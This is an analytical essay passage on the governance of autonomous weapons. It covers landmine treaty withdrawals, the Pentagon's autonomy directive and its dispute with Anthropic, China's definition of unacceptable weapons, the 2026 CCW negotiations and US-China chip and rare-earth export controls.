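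The difference between democracies and autocracies supports part of the argument, since a treaty seems to restrain some parties more than others. The reciprocity counts against the premise that law-abiding states keep complying when their enemies do not. It also suggests that mutual ratification makes a threat to respond to violations more effective. Autonomous weapons resemble chemical weapons in that headquarters decides whether troops may use them. But an enemy may be unable to tell whether a machine or a soldier chose a target, and so may not detect a breach it would otherwise respond to. Morrow's data also cover conduct in war, not secret development in peacetime, and some states may ratify only the treaties they already intend to obey.

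### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The five states were responding to their fear of Russia, which has never joined the treaty and has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, rather than to cheating by a treaty member.

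Their departure shows that a rival's refusal to sign can weaken a ban, but also that law-abiding states can withdraw from it. A party can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends, so a government that fears war has a reason to leave early. Rearming also takes time. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012. An army might restore an autonomous mode to its drones much faster, provided the treaty banning that mode had let it continue the research.

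Supporters of bans reply that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among states that never join. Adam Bower (2015) made this case for landmines in *Norms Without the Great Powers*. The United States stayed outside the treaty but stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and made almost no use of them after the 1991 Gulf War. Most countries that once produced them have stopped. However, the American export ban came five years before the treaty, so the wider campaign against mines deserves some of the credit. The stigma has also weakened. In November 2024 President Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the treaty. Russia, the non-party that most worried the five states, had shown little sign of restraint.

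A stigma against autonomous weapons might be harder to create than the one against landmines. A landmine injury is recognisable, but a drone strike leaves the same wounds whether a person or a machine chose the target.

### The Pentagon's own limits

The United States has restricted its own autonomous weapons since 2012 without waiting for its rivals. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the current version, from January 2023, senior officials must approve many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, its targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

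These limits are loose. An official who worked on the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, and as of 2019 no weapon had needed to go through it, according to a spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense. The phrase "appropriate levels" also allows very little judgement. Mako and Al-Thani point to Gaza, where Israeli operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each target that the Lavender system generated. The directive is weak evidence on whether one-sided restraint harms the state that adopts it, because it may have restrained the United States too little to do much harm.

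Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The passage ordering the update cites the rapid progress of AI and the need to respect the chain of command, while the complaint about competitors appears only in the memorandum's opening section. The deadline fell on 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. Meanwhile, it was pressing ahead with autonomous weapons. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

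The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act in June that would write the directive's review process into law. The draft would also require a means of stopping a weapon and records of how it selected its targets. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology as well, so its members evidently did not think such limits would leave US forces behind.

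### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits alone. Under a Pentagon policy from early 2026, suppliers must let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon promptly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

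Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) reports that the company would not license its models for such weapons until it could ensure that the weapons wouldn't fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic was saying that the weapon's failures would do its owner too much harm, whatever an adversary does.

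The government's case concerned control over the supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

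Neither Anthropic's point about reliability nor the argument that won on appeal depends on how adversaries behave. Rivalry with other powers was part of the background, since the Pentagon's January strategy sought "Military AI Dominance". The June memorandum addressed suppliers and enemies together, directing agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that troops depend on.

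The clearest example in the dispute of limits disadvantaging those who keep them was between companies. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work to OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms. Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company willing to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". The Pentagon could not switch immediately. US forces reportedly relied on Claude for their operations in Iran hours after the designation, and the Pentagon had six months to remove it. OpenAI says that it restricts the military to cloud access so that nobody can build its models directly into weapons. Its agreement also refers to the Pentagon's existing policy on human control, which Trump has since ordered the department to rewrite.

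## Treaty talks and export controls as tools of competition

Governments that doubt their rivals will obey a treaty can still compete over its terms. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its doctrine for using law this way "legal warfare". It is one of the PLA's "three warfares", alongside public opinion warfare and psychological warfare, and the PLA wrote all three into its regulations on political work in 2003. According to *Winning Without Fighting* (Cheng, 2012), a study of Chinese military writings for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, a side using legal warfare argues that it obeys the law, accuses its enemy of breaking it, and defends its own violations. This work begins in peacetime so that the legal case is ready before fighting starts.

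According to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), the PLA also speaks of "restriction through law" and prefers exploiting legal frameworks to being bound by them. Dunlap accused America's enemies of something similar in 2001, but the PLA presents it as its own practice. The doctrine alone is weak evidence about any particular proposal at the CCW, since Chinese diplomats and officers may not want the same things.

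### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, modelled on the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its position paper of April 2018 did not repeat that support. A few days later, on 13 April, its delegation announced that China wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners reported that the delegation stressed the ban would cover use only. On the same day, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

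The contest was consistent with the proposal, because a ban on use would leave every state free to develop and stockpile the weapons. But such a ban might suit China, which could keep building while campaigners pressed Western governments to hold back. Inspectors would have no violation to find until a war began. Kania suggested that Beijing might be trying to put pressure on democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue, but cited no Chinese document that sets out such a plan.

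In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and again proposed a legal ban, this time on weapons with all five traits below. The last column applies the traits to a hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. This one chooses its own target from a stored list of military vehicles, and its operator can recall it.

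| Trait | China's description | The loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Doubtful, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it attacks only listed vehicles |
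| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software stays the same in flight |

This munition falls outside the ban solely because it can be recalled, even though it is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. A manufacturer could exempt a much cruder weapon by adding a stop button, even if no operator would have time to press it. China classes weapons as "acceptable" if people can suspend them at any time and use them in line with rules such as distinction and proportionality. Each state would decide for itself how to regulate these weapons.

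One reading is that China wrote its definition so that it would restrict no one. The law of armed conflict already forbids a weapon that kills regardless of its target, and few generals would want one they could not stop. The PLA also had a broader definition in its 2011 dictionary of military terms, which Kania quotes. The dictionary described an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

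The more generous reading is that China sincerely fears machines that do not exist yet. The blinding laser protocol, which China took as its model, also banned a weapon before armies had used it in war. Kania adds that the PLA values central control and is reluctant to give even human subordinates much autonomy. Both readings could be true, because China could fear uncontrollable weapons and also be pleased that it could probably sign its own ban and keep every weapon it now has.

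China has since made its support for a binding instrument conditional. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported one "when the conditions are mature", which requires states to agree first on working definitions and the scope of the rules. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, this position lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles while leaving room for supervised autonomous weapons. It also lets Beijing decide when the conditions are mature, because the CCW cannot adopt a definition that China rejects.

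### The deletions of September 2026

A CCW expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. On the last day of its final session, in early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a duty for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. A small delegation would have struggled to check every change in that time.

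Human Rights Watch found that the final version also no longer mentioned the design and development of the weapons, or the need to explain and trace their decisions. Investigators would need this information to establish who was responsible for an unlawful strike. The text kept a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Nearly 130 countries accepted the text on 5 September, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It was not legally binding, but it could become the basis of a treaty.

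Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Washington had also formally asked at least six governments to back its position on the draft. One diplomat took this as a sign that the United States wanted a consensus. India and Turkey shared the US preference for something closer to guidelines than a treaty.

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, summarised in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). It proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument, which it argued states could adopt sooner than a treaty and update as technology changed. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the states that ratified it. The United States added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently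 indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

These are serious arguments, and the last follows Dunlap's view that a weapon's effects matter more than how it produces them. But it is less persuasive because American diplomats had just helped to delete the words "predictable" and "reliable", and a commander who cannot predict a weapon's behaviour cannot judge what it will do to civilians. The American lawyers may have thought the words too vague for a legal text, or unnecessary because existing law already covers the point. The State Department did not answer the Post's questions.

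### How one party can stop the CCW

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference to decide what would follow the expert group's work. The parties decide by consensus, which means that no party objects, and they do not fall back on a majority vote. Any one of the 128 parties can therefore block the agenda, the mandate for talks, each phrase of a draft and the finished agreement, so the others often weaken a text in advance to avoid an objection.

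Russia used this power before the conference had properly begun. In the previous week it had already prevented two annual CCW meetings from adopting an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). It complained that the European Union, an observer at these meetings since 1995, was abusing its status to "politicise the discussion", by which it meant condemning the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and their session to stop if any party said an observer had become political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected.

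Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference, and delegates had to meet informally all week. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says many delegations regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza. Some delegations may therefore have sympathized with Russia's complaint. But the remedy Russia proposed would have let any single party silence every observer, including the humanitarian groups.

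The conference had two proposals for a treaty mandate. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted three negotiating sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The other proposal, from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, allowed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

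A majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, is the fullest account of what happened to it. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed a weaker alternative to each important word. On Friday night the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft wording was that states should "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and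 restrictions.

The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The change of verb may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the treaty five years later. But that resolution called for a convention, whereas the CCW mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, and any party can veto an attempt to make it binding. The United States did not get everything it wanted either, since the mandate lasts two years instead of five and does not rule out a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

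### Counting the supporters

Campaigners and officials cite very different numbers of supporting states. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries worldwide in favour of a binding instrument, though this tally does not show how many would accept a particular text. The group says more than 70 are ready to negotiate. At the midpoint of the November conference, it counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

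On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", while five voted against and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, so the countries that voted for it supported negotiations but not necessarily a treaty. A Human Rights Watch official told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany wanted in November to leave open whether the instrument would be binding (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*).

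The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China was not among them, and the accounts by Løvold, Deen and the Associated Press blame Russia and the United States, not China, for the November result. This is weak evidence that China wanted a treaty, because an open-ended process suits its demand for agreed definitions first, and it had no need to object while Russia was doing so.

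### Obstruction and the label

Russia and the United States used the rules of the talks to protect their freedom to develop weapons, but this counts as lawfare only if the term is used loosely. They were not using law as a substitute for force, since military force could not have kept the word "negotiate" out of a UN document. Finkelstein's definition also covers legal means that serve military goals, such as avoiding limits on new weapons. But that would make every refusal to join an arms treaty lawfare, including the ordinary diplomacy she wanted to exclude.

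The term "lawfare" better fits a state that promotes a ban it expects only its rivals to obey. Kittrie calls this a compliance-leverage disparity, and Kania suspected China of it in 2018. Russia and the United States did the opposite in November when they openly rejected a new rule that would have bound all states, including them.

Their veto works only inside the CCW. States negotiated the landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008 outside it, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged governments to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons. Rauf expects governments' decision to depend on what the CCW produces by 2028. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, so its supporters have to weigh stronger rules against the absence of the states whose weapons worry them most.

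### Export controls and China's response

A government can also use law against a rival without the rival's agreement, as in Dunlap's example of the satellite pictures of Afghanistan. In October 2001 the US military's mapping agency began paying Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to its Ikonos satellite's pictures of the war zone. The Taliban had no say in the contract, which worked because no other company was then selling pictures as sharp.

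American controls on AI chips depend on a similar shortage of suppliers. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The department argued that China was using such chips to speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. The controls most affect the large data centres that train AI models or run targeting software. They affect loitering munitions much less, because a loitering munition can recognise a vehicle with a far weaker chip.

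Companies can design around a technical limit, just as a weapons maker could design around China's five traits. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and data transfer speed, with the latter set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cut the transfer speed of one chip to 400 and sold it in China as the A800, until the department closed the gap a year later. In December 2025 President Trump moved to loosen the controls, saying Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The department added case-by-case licensing for such chips to its rules in January 2026. Export limits are harder to defend as a substitute for military force when the government will relax them for a share of the sales.

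China has answered with controls on materials that American industry needs. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets of missiles and electric motors. In October it announced wider controls, copying the American practice of restricting exports by foreign companies. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licensing in place.

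China also used competition law. In December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls, the Chinese market regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid. The timing suggests that China used the case as a bargaining tool, though Nvidia may also have broken the conditions. After the October meeting, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

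Dunlap's neutral definition could cover much of this, since he counted the sanctions that denied Iraq's air force spare parts as lawfare. Kittrie likewise included American financial sanctions on Iran. The governments avoid the word. American officials describe the chip rules as narrow national security measures, while Beijing calls them an abuse of export controls and insists that its own licensing is not a ban. Finkelstein's narrower test would include rules meant to slow a rival's weapons programme but exclude an antitrust case opened for leverage in a trade dispute. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman trace this kind of power to control over the hubs of global networks. On their account, a licence rule works only because the rival cannot easily buy elsewhere.

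Each side can also respond faster in the trade dispute than under an autonomous weapons ban. Both governments publish their controls, and companies notice within weeks when licences stop arriving, so retaliation is fast and the two sides could exchange one suspension for another in 2025. Under a weapons ban, a secret change to a drone's software would not alert the other side in this way.
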